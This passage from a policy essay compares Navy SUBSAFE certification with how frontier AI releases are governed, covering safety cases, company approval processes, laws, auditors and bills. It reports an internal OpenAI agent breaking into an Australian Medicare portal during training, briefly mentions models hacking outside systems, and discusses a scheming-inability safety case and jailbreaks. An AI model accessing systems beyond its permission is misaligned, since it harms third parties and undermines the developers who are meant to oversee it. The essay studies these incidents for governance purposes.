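Les Chambers, an engineer in the same discussion, argued that developers can choose which facts to present under any system. Leveson answered that a prescribed process avoids the problem because the developer does not choose what to show the regulator. A fixed list of tests does make it harder to leave out a test with embarrassing results, but the people reading the results can still explain them away, as Portsmouth's managers did with Thresher's pipe joints.

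Two of her other objections are that regulators would need enough expertise to judge any argument a company might invent, and enough staff to do it. Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. Staff numbers matter less for AI, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. The shortage of expertise is probably worse, since most of the people who understand these models work for the companies that make them.

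Her final objection is that nobody has shown safety cases work better than the alternatives. Civil aviation and SUBSAFE have excellent records without them. But it is just as hard to isolate what SUBSAFE contributed to the Navy's record, and Leveson herself warns against comparing accident rates across industries and countries.

Leveson also concluded that it is premature to set goals before engineers have methods for checking whether a design meets them, which applies especially well to AI. She had studied a new air traffic control standard that set goals and left the methods open. A long list of experts had approved the standard, but she found that the supporting analysis missed important cases and used invented probabilities.

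AI developers are in that position now, but fixed requirements do not solve the problem, because nobody can know which requirements would make a model safe without being able to tell whether it is safe. Tracy White, another participant, complained that engineers from a prescriptive background would say a system was safe because they had done x, y and z, without explaining why those steps were enough.

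### How sure is sure enough?

A safety case that concludes "the risk is acceptable" leaves open how likely that conclusion is to be right. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify that likelihood for the cyber template. The fragment they examined had seven components, all of which had to hold for the conclusion to follow. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3 per cent confident in each component.

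If a case has seven independent components and confidence in each is 99.3 per cent, overall confidence is 0.993^7, or about 95 per cent. The other method adds up the doubts, and seven doubts of 0.7 per cent come to about 5 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence in each component, which would be high for a claim about what hackers will do next year, overall confidence falls to about 70 per cent. A case with 30 such components would need about 99.8 per cent confidence in each to reach 95 per cent overall.

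Separate arguments for the same conclusion would strengthen a safety case. If two independent arguments each had a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, there would be only a 4 per cent chance that both were wrong. But arguments about AI safeguards are rarely that independent, because one new jailbreak may defeat both the model's refusals and the filter.

Barrett and colleagues also tried using several language models as a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

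Even 95 per cent confidence in a safety case's argument is far too low for the example objective of 1 in 10 million. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The overall risk is then at least 1 in 20,000 a year, 500 times the target. Goemans and colleagues avoided numerical risk thresholds because nobody can yet evaluate them reliably, and SUBSAFE rejects calculated probabilities for much the same reason.

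### Starting before the model exists

Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but think AI researchers have adopted the name without enough of the method. In older industries, engineers begin the case when they begin the design. They identify hazards, decide how to remove or reduce each one, and keep a log until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly start with a finished model and the question of whether it is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and that passing its test flights is only part of the evidence.

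They warn that a safety case written late can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision the company has already made. An early case for biological weapons would cover what the developer removed from the training data and what the finished model refuses to say, and would record who accepted the remaining risk.

This criticism is largely right, though a developer cannot plan for every hazard. Aircraft designers know roughly what a wing will do before they build it, while AI developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it. Writing a safety case early would still force developers to decide, before they had spent the money and set a launch date, what they would do if a dangerous ability appeared.

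### Combining arguments with requirements

Developers can use both approaches. Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, recommended both fixed rules and goals, according to Wilkinson. Under the British nuclear guidance quoted in the 2014 discussion, a safety case should show that the plant meets the relevant standards and that the operator has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

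Chambers had done something similar on a three-year project with 50 people for an underground railway in Asia. The standards prescribed much of the engineering process and also required a safety case. He set out what the team had planned, what it had done and the evidence for it, then checked that the team had dealt with every hazard in the log.

The developer of a frontier model would use the safety case to explain why a particular set of requirements is enough, and objective quality evidence (OQE) to show that it had met them. Suppose the developer claims that ordinary users cannot get serious help with a cyberattack. The argument might depend on a filter that blocks at least 99 per cent of a secret set of jailbreaks, and on a monitor that covers every session. An inspector could check both from records. Reviewers could then concentrate on whether 99 per cent is high enough, which would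 remain a matter of judgement.

This also makes the confidence problem more manageable. If good records raised confidence in six of Barrett's seven components to 99.9 per cent each, the seventh, that the requirements are sufficient, would need only about 95.6 per cent for the same overall result. That may still be out of reach, but at least the main doubt would be about one known component.

Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could gradually turn the best practices found in safety cases into precise rules for later models of similar capability. Feakins and colleagues object that hard standards are static and that safety cases should stay flexible. The Navy's experience favours Buhl and colleagues on this point. It revised its certification criterion repeatedly, which shows that rules can keep up if somebody is responsible for revising them.

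### Safety cases in use by late 2026

Google has gone furthest in making safety cases part of a release process. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that a corporate governance body would have to approve the safety case before general release of a model with critical capabilities. That September, it said it conducted such reviews before external launches. The April 2026 framework keeps the requirement. For a model below the critical levels, the company generally relies on the older argument that the model is too weak to do severe harm, and does not require a safety case.

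Google DeepMind has also published a safety case arguing that a model was not capable of scheming, or secretly working against its developers. Outside reviewers found new concerns serious enough to affect the case's scope and its usefulness for decisions (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). Publishing the case made that criticism possible, and the reviewers' findings are a good reason not to rely on a company's internal review alone.

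Other developers have mostly published plans and guidance. According to AISI, Anthropic included "affirmative cases" in its early plans for more dangerous models. OpenAI issued guidelines on safety cases for training in September 2026. Businesses that build products on frontier models could use the developer's safety case in their own, but *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that developers do not make their safety cases available.

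AISI has worked mainly on designs for future cases. In 2024 it said that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those available then, and it set out to sketch such cases in detail with AI companies and research groups. Its researchers contributed to the cyber template and later sketched a case based on control. These documents describe what a developer would have to prove, but they do not certify any particular model.

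Google's process comes closest to a SUBSAFE certification meeting, since someone has to approve the safety case before the model is released. The framework assigns that decision to "the appropriate governance function", but its governance section names no post or committee.

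## Who decides on a release inside an AI company

Anthropic and OpenAI publish more than Google about who decides on a release. At both companies, the chief executive makes the final decision, alone or with one colleague.

### Approval at three developers

At Anthropic, staff experts assess the company's models and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and outside experts usually comment on it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether a model may go ahead. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, learn of the decision afterwards. The decision needs their approval only when it relies heavily on the argument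 that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other developers already create.

OpenAI's staff compile a Capabilities Report on what a model can do and, if it is dangerous enough, a Safeguards Report on how the company will limit the harm. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from several departments, reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's April 2025 framework gives the decision to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who can also accept any remaining risk. Leadership can decide without the group, so the group cannot hold up a decision. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve for a year at a time.

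OpenAI's board is a stronger check, at least in principle, because it can reverse a decision. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) also said that the board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a major release over unresolved safety concerns. But the framework does not require the committee's agreement before a release.

These rules may not last. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, though it still applied the existing version in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. Outsiders also can't be sure who now prepares the evidence. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

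| | US Navy | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembles the evidence | Programme manager, from the yard's records | Staff experts | Staff | Staff |
| Reviews it | Technical authority and safety office | Colleagues, usually with outside experts | Safety Advisory Group | Not named |
| Approves | Certifying official | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designee | "The appropriate governance function" |
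| Can block | Any of the three parties, or the certifying official | Apparently either approver; in some cases the board or the trust | Chief executive or designee; the board | The same function |
| Must vouch by name | Programme manager, contractor, engineers, workers | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The last row shows the largest difference from the Navy. None of the three policies requires a named person to sign a statement that the evidence for a particular model is true and complete. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules. Its section on responsibility for managing risk names two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC and OpenAI Ireland Limited, and the Irish company's board, but no individual. OpenAI's head of safety systems explained the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but the public still does not know who made it.

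### One executive for schedule and safety

Neither an AI company's chief executive nor the Navy's certifying official is neutral, but the Navy official cannot certify a submarine while the technical authority or the safety office objects. OpenAI's chief executive can release a model against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, much as NASA's Administrator overruled his engineering and safety officials in 2006.

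Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closer to having the Navy's kind of veto, because the policy requires both the officer and the chief executive to decide. But the policy has no stated procedure for when they disagree. The same officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, oversees how staff apply it and receives reports of violations. The Navy divides that work between the technical authority and the safety office.

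The officer may also have a stake in the product. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, took on the post in 2024, according to AI Productivity. If he still holds it, one of the two people who judge whether a model is safe enough also helps lead the research that produces it. He would certainly understand the evidence, which not all safety officers do.

Naval Reactors puts schedule and safety under one person and has an excellent safety record, which is a reasonable argument for AI companies to do the same. A single decision-maker also can't blame a committee. The argument is weaker for an AI company's chief executive, who has investors to satisfy and rivals who may release first. The director of Naval Reactors has nothing to sell and serves long enough to still be in the job when a bad decision comes to light.

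The judgement of these few people matters more at Anthropic than it used to. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pausing if it could not put the required protections in place in time. In February 2026 it replaced that rule, arguing that if one careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That could well be true, but the change also means that the chief executive and the officer now weigh benefits against risks in cases where a written rule would once have required them to stop.

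### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Staff who think a release is unsafe also need to be able to say so without losing their jobs. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

Chan (2026) reports both accounts in the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust, said its work requires a high degree of trust, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not identify the information or the policies.

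The researchers deny mishandling anything. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he was given no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

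The safety researchers fired by OpenAI addressed their letter to the Safety Advisory Group, the board's safety committee and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They warned that the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that had been normal a week earlier.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something he should have withheld, and a company can enforce a genuine confidentiality rule more strictly against people whose conclusions it dislikes. An outsider could not decide between the accounts without the messages, the policies and some idea of how OpenAI had treated similar cases. The evidence that other staff are now afraid is thin, since it comes from the people OpenAI dismissed.

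The dispute exposes a gap in the usual protections. Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can report a suspected violation. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, promises to protect the people who make them, and sends complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to at least one board member. In March, Anthropic (2026) published an update that also lets staff ask informally whether something might break the policy. These rules all protect people from punishment for raising a concern. They help much less when the company gives a different reason for a dismissal, whether honestly or as a pretext. An investigator independent of the company's leadership could determine whether the stated reason was the real one, and the remaining staff would have more grounds to believe the finding.

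Talking to outside evaluators is particularly awkward for an AI company's staff. A Navy auditor has a right to the shipyard's records, so a welder who answers the auditor's questions isn't being disloyal to the yard. OpenAI invited the evaluator METR in and decided what its staff could tell METR. If researchers can lose their jobs for an honest mistake about those limits, they will tend to share too little, and the evaluator's report will be worse.

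### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI was slow to pass on another kind of bad news in the summer of 2026. An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government gave parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent read parts of the portal's program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

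| Interval | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the Australian agency | At least 29 days |
| From the email to someone reading it | Almost 36 hours |
| From the email to the prime minister's office hearing of it | 9 days |

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). A Navy shipyard must report a significant problem within 24 hours of finding it, so the fair comparison is with the 29 days in the second row. Under the Navy's rule, Australia would have heard by 13 August.

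OpenAI had wanted to finish investigating so that it could send a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Under the Navy's rule, that is not a reason to wait, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, now seems to agree. He told an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and that the company would now notify affected parties immediately. Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same inquiry his company would have reported a breach within days.

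A 24-hour rule would not have shortened the first interval, which was longer. OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed its agents' past activity after the Hugging Face incident, so the earlier failure was in monitoring. The rule would not have helped much at the receiving end either. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day, whereas a SUBSAFE report goes to an office that is expecting it. The news may also have been slow to reach OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, earlier in September, and Marles said Altman had not mentioned the breach.

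No release decision could have prevented this breach, because OpenAI had not released the model. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it happened during training, on an internal model without the safeguards of its public products. The Navy covers this stage for submarines with a separate approval for sea trials. OpenAI argued for something similar in its September guidelines on safety cases, saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

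### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Companies can voluntarily sign the EU Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The table covers the main rules in all three for the largest developers.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
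| Responsible people | Company describes its internal governance | The bill passed in 2025 called for designated senior staff; later amendments brought the Act closer to SB 53 | Company divides responsibility among its managers and board |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| False statements | Company may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Similar | Under the AI Act, regulators can fine a company for misleading them |
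| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on these risks; company must run an anonymous channel | Left to general employment law | Signatories promise not to retaliate; EU whistleblower law also applies |

The EU Code comes closest to the Navy's division of powers. It recommends that the managers who run research and products be responsible for the risks they create, that another executive monitor those risks, and that someone else provide assurance that the system works. The monitoring executive must not also run research or product development. A chief science officer could hardly fill that role, but Anthropic could give it to someone other than its Responsible Scaling Officer.

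Probably none of these rules would have made OpenAI tell Australia about the Medicare breach. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers injuries and deaths, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in ways that raise catastrophic risk. Reading a portal's program files probably doesn't meet that definition. The EU Code sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but those reports go to European regulators. In other cases, under OpenAI's governance framework, staff judge whether the law requires a report or whether contacting anyone else is "advisable". Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, which would take that choice away.

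SB 53 might not help the three researchers much either. It protects an employee's disclosures to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with power to act, if the employee reasonably believes there is a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Outside evaluators are not on that list, but California could add those whom the company itself has engaged.

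All three sets of rules put the main penalties on the company. California's penalty is up to $1 million per violation, according to TensorFeed, an amount a frontier developer would barely notice. None of the rules requires an individual to sign off on a release. Elaine Thomas, the metallurgist in Tacoma, went to prison for defrauding a customer, the government. An employee who altered a test score in a system card might be liable under general fraud law, but a prosecutor would first have to show who had relied on the score and what they had lost.

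### Would personal signatures help?

The United States has tested personal signatures on a large scale in company accounts. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and finance chief of every listed company to certify each quarterly and annual report. They must state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood, that they have assessed the controls behind the figures, and that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the act is wilful. The chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company, signs such a certificate every quarter, but nobody there has to sign one for a frontier model.

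The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that after the Act companies did less to inflate their reported profits through accounting estimates, but more by changing the business itself, for example by cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. This can harm a company without making its accounts false. New audit rules and the scandals themselves also changed behaviour in those years, so the signatures can't explain the whole shift. An AI executive who had to certify only the biological tests might likewise become very careful about those and less careful about everything else.

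Having to sign a certificate can trouble an executive's conscience, but the signature may do little to help convict him. HealthSouth, a hospital company, had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. Its finance chief, Weston Smith, testified that he had balked at signing the new certificate in August 2002. He gave in, but went to prosecutors the following March. The chief executive, Richard Scrushy, had also signed. He maintained that his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

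Scrushy's defence of ignorance would be even easier to make in an AI company, where the chief executive may honestly not understand an evaluation. Many listed companies address this problem by having divisional managers sign for their own figures before the chief executive signs for the whole. The Navy similarly requires signatures from the welder upwards. Its programme manager must also sign, because otherwise the blame could stay with whoever signed at the bottom.

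Fear of signing is a real objection, but companies still found chief executives after Sarbanes–Oxley made certifying financial reports part of the job. Executives could sign because accounting has detailed standards and the certification covers only what they know. Nobody could honestly certify that GPT-6.2 Astra is safe, because OpenAI has not published a standard that would settle the question. If the law required that certification anyway, careful people would refuse the job, leaving it to less careful ones. A person could reasonably sign a narrower statement that staff ran the listed tests on the version for sale and that the report includes every bad result the signer knows of.

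Penalizing people for statements they know are false also gives them a reason to avoid finding out. Sarbanes–Oxley partly prevents this by requiring executives to assess their own controls before they sign. An equivalent rule for AI models would require whoever signs the release to ask each evaluator, in writing, about any failed or abandoned tests, and to keep the answers.

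## Outside auditors and government approval

A signed statement about a model's tests is worth more if somebody outside the company can check it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his administration's official term for AI. The companies agreed to bring in outside auditors. The Accord is voluntary, and Congress is considering three bills that would go further.

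### What the auditors would check

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of checks that each company should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should stop models from breaking into other systems.
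2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The auditor therefore examines the company's controls, much as a Navy functional audit examines a shipyard rather than a single submarine. A clean report would mean that the company is good at testing and containing its models, but it would not establish that a particular model is fit for release.

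The White House has since blurred the distinction between auditing controls and monitoring models. In December it said the companies would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Monitoring models is a bigger job than auditing controls, and customers may assume the auditors are doing both.

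Nothing in the Accord lets the auditor stop a release. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the government announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

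The board committee is still an improvement, because it lets an auditor report problems to someone other than the executives who want to launch. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives would find it harder to dismiss a written report that the directors had already received.

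### Auditors before standards

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed that by 31 December it would form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish.

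The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before there is a standard to audit against. The Navy issued SUBSAFE's requirements 200 days after creating the programme, then certified submarines against them. The AI companies have a shorter schedule, with 124 days between the signing and the deadline for standards. The problem is that each company is to write its own standards, with an auditor it has already chosen.

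A company whose standard is only that it "monitors its agents for unauthorised access" could meet it and still take weeks to notice a break-in, as OpenAI did with the Australian Medicare portal. If the standard required staff to review every alert within 24 hours, an auditor could compare alert and review times and count the failures. A company that expects an audit has some reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

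An auditor hired early can point out a vague standard before the company adopts it. But Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that an evaluator who helped design the controls may not judge them objectively. A company could avoid this by hiring one firm to advise and another to audit. The auditor could also spend the first month recording which controls exist, so that nobody can later present an old control as an improvement.

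The standards do not have to be perfect in January, because the companies can revise them, as the Navy did with its own criterion. The six companies have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. But shared standards written by the companies themselves could easily end up only as strict as the least careful company will accept.

### Who pays the auditor

The companies hire the auditors, so presumably they will pay them. The Accord doesn't specify who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai is right to criticize this gap, though she runs a firm that sells AI audits and would probably benefit from strict rules about who may carry them out. Under the Accord, two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and one of them could leave its worst risks out of the audit.

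Good experimental evidence suggests that how auditors are paid affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent.

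For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants also cut their pollution.

The six AI companies could copy this arrangement without waiting for Congress. They would pay into a common fund, and a third party would choose each company's auditor and send a second team to repeat a sample of the tests. Repeating tests would be harder than in Gujarat, where anyone with the right instrument could measure emissions from the same chimney. Repeat tests would work best for controls that leave logs and timestamps.

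### Three bills in Congress

Even before the Accord, a coalition including the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted audits to be mandatory rather than voluntary. Its letter to Senate leaders on 16 September asked for independent audits against standards set by the government, "not AI companies" (ARI, 2026).

None of the three main bills had become law by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

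The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Republican congressman Jay Obernolte proposed the original version in July. It called for risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depended on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A later revision by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has no binding federal safety standards, so a government that blocked a model under it might struggle to say which requirement the model had failed.

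Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would examine the model, as they would under FRONTIER. The important difference is that under MONITOR a model would stay unreleased until the government acted, as an uncertified submarine stays at the pier, whereas under FRONTIER the government would have to step in to stop a release.

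By contrast, a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Evidence of that kind would rarely exist before a release. Portsmouth's test results were a good reason to keep Thresher in the yard, but nobody could have proved to a judge that the boat was about to sink.

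The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, is the proposal most like SUBSAFE. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, said in the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), that companies should first be able to show "they've done their homework."

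These evaluators would resemble the Navy supervisors at private shipyards, except that they would not also be responsible for delivering the product on time. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may come to share their outlook or hope for a job there. The government could reduce that risk by rotating evaluators between companies.

### Private certifiers and a gate before training

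Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the Trump White House on AI, proposed a private version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to write standards and certify developers. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. A developer that broke the rules could lose its certificate, and a negligent certifier could lose its licence.

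Private certifiers could probably revise their standards faster than a government department, and could pay enough to hire people who understand the models. They would also compete for customers, and might win business most easily by asking less of developers. The threat of losing their licence is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the government notices lax certification before an accident reveals it, so the government would still need its own experts.

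In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body. Such a body could supply the common requirements that the Accord lacks, but it could delay a release only if a law or a binding contract gave it that power.

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval system modeled on those for aircraft and medicines. Only the largest AI projects would need permission, once before large-scale training and again before release. Requiring approval before training is valuable because some harm, such as the Medicare breach, happens before any release decision. Salvador acknowledges that specifying what makes a model ready for release would be difficult, the same problem that leaves the Accord's auditors without a standard.

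| Scheme | Who writes the requirements | Who gathers the evidence | Who can refuse a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBSAFE | The Navy | The contractor, with Navy staff checking | The certifying official, or any of the three parties at the meeting |
| White House Accord | Each company | The company and the auditor it hires | Only the company |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | The government, if it steps in |
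| MONITOR Act | A new federal regulator | Independent verification organisations | The government, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The government | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary |
| Ball's proposal | Licensed private certifiers | The same certifiers | Only the company, which would lose legal protection without a certificate |
| *Certified Safe* | A regulator | Experimenters, under the regulator's scrutiny | The regulator, before training and again before release |

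### Who is liable for harm

The SAFE AI Act would add to developers' liability and Ball's plan would remove some of it, but they mostly concern different harms, so Congress could adopt both. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, such as breaking into a company's network without instructions. Ball would protect developers when a customer deliberately misuses a model.

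The liability rule in the SAFE draft would settle whether a company can excuse itself by saying its model acted autonomously, a question already before a court. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach, and according to Duball, the plaintiffs argue that the company can't use this excuse. The Accord leaves such questions to existing law.

Liability can't replace certification, because a company can pay only what it has. Lawsuits can make a developer more careful about a breach that costs its victims $50 million, but they add little deterrence against a disaster whose damages would be many times what the developer could pay. If the certifier makes a mistake, Ball's trade-off might also prevent victims from suing a developer whose product should never have had a certificate.

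### Has the government been holding back releases?

Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in August 2026 that the US government was holding back releases based on unspecified criteria. Trump's executive order in June had created only a voluntary 30-day review, in which companies could give national security agencies early access to models with strong cyber abilities. The order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

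The complaint about unspecified criteria is well supported. Fortune (2026) reported on 6 August that the US government was keeping its rules private. Companies that publish their models' files for anyone to download were unsure whether they could submit a model or what submitting one would mean. Some feared that customers would prefer rivals' "government-approved" products.

The evidence that the government was holding back releases is thinner. Hashim and colleagues wrote in December that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would "in effect" formalise what the administration was already doing, which suggests that the voluntary review had become hard to refuse. It does not show that officials ordered a company to hold a particular model. Even without an order, a company might delay a release to avoid annoying a government that regulates it and buys from it.

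A certifying official is supposed to hold back a doubtful model, and the Navy would not object to that. But a shipyard knows which requirements its submarine must meet and which audit findings it has to resolve. When the criteria are secret, a developer can't design a model to meet them, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat companies equally. Equal treatment is a practical concern because this administration has a political quarrel with Anthropic.

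### Capture, delay and too few auditors

Government approval does not prevent a company from gaining too much influence over its certifier. The Federal Aviation Administration must approve every type of American airliner, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing staff did so for the 737 MAX, and two Boeing pilots misled the agency about a new flight-control system. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The agency could have refused certification but did not know enough to do so. The evaluators in the SAFE draft would be better placed because they would run tests themselves.

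Trump gave a different reason for leaving the companies to police themselves. He said it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". It is hard, but SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute have both done it with OpenAI's models, and SecureBio found a fault in time for OpenAI to fix it.

The shortage of auditors is more serious. If each of the six companies needed a team as large as a typical Navy audit team, they would need 120 to 180 people in total. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand models while professional auditors understand controls and evidence, and neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's work. Mixed teams would help, and much of the checking is fairly ordinary. An experienced bank auditor could test who has access to a model's files without knowing how to train one.

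AI companies would be unlikely to audit one another the way the Navy's shipyards do, because OpenAI, for example, would not want Google's engineers reading its records. Former employees could do the audits, though many own shares in their old companies.

Delay matters because new models come out quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so a 30-day review that began only when a model was finished would take up 40 per cent of the time between releases. Reviewers can shorten the delay by starting during the final tests. If they had started on 26 October, when SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra, a 30-day review would have delayed the launch by only eight days.

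Legislation can also take effect too slowly. Most of the SAFE draft's measures would not apply for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. At its pace that autumn, OpenAI could release seven more models before the full rules applied. The government could shorten the wait by starting with checks that are already possible, such as confirming that the model on sale is the one testers examined.

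### Competitors abroad

Opponents of approval rules worry that American companies would lose ground to foreign ones. A country can apply the same rule to everyone who sells there, and the United States already does this with foreign aircraft. Such a rule is less effective against a foreign developer who publishes a model's files, since people can download them from anywhere. The government could stop American cloud companies from offering the model, but some people would still run it themselves.

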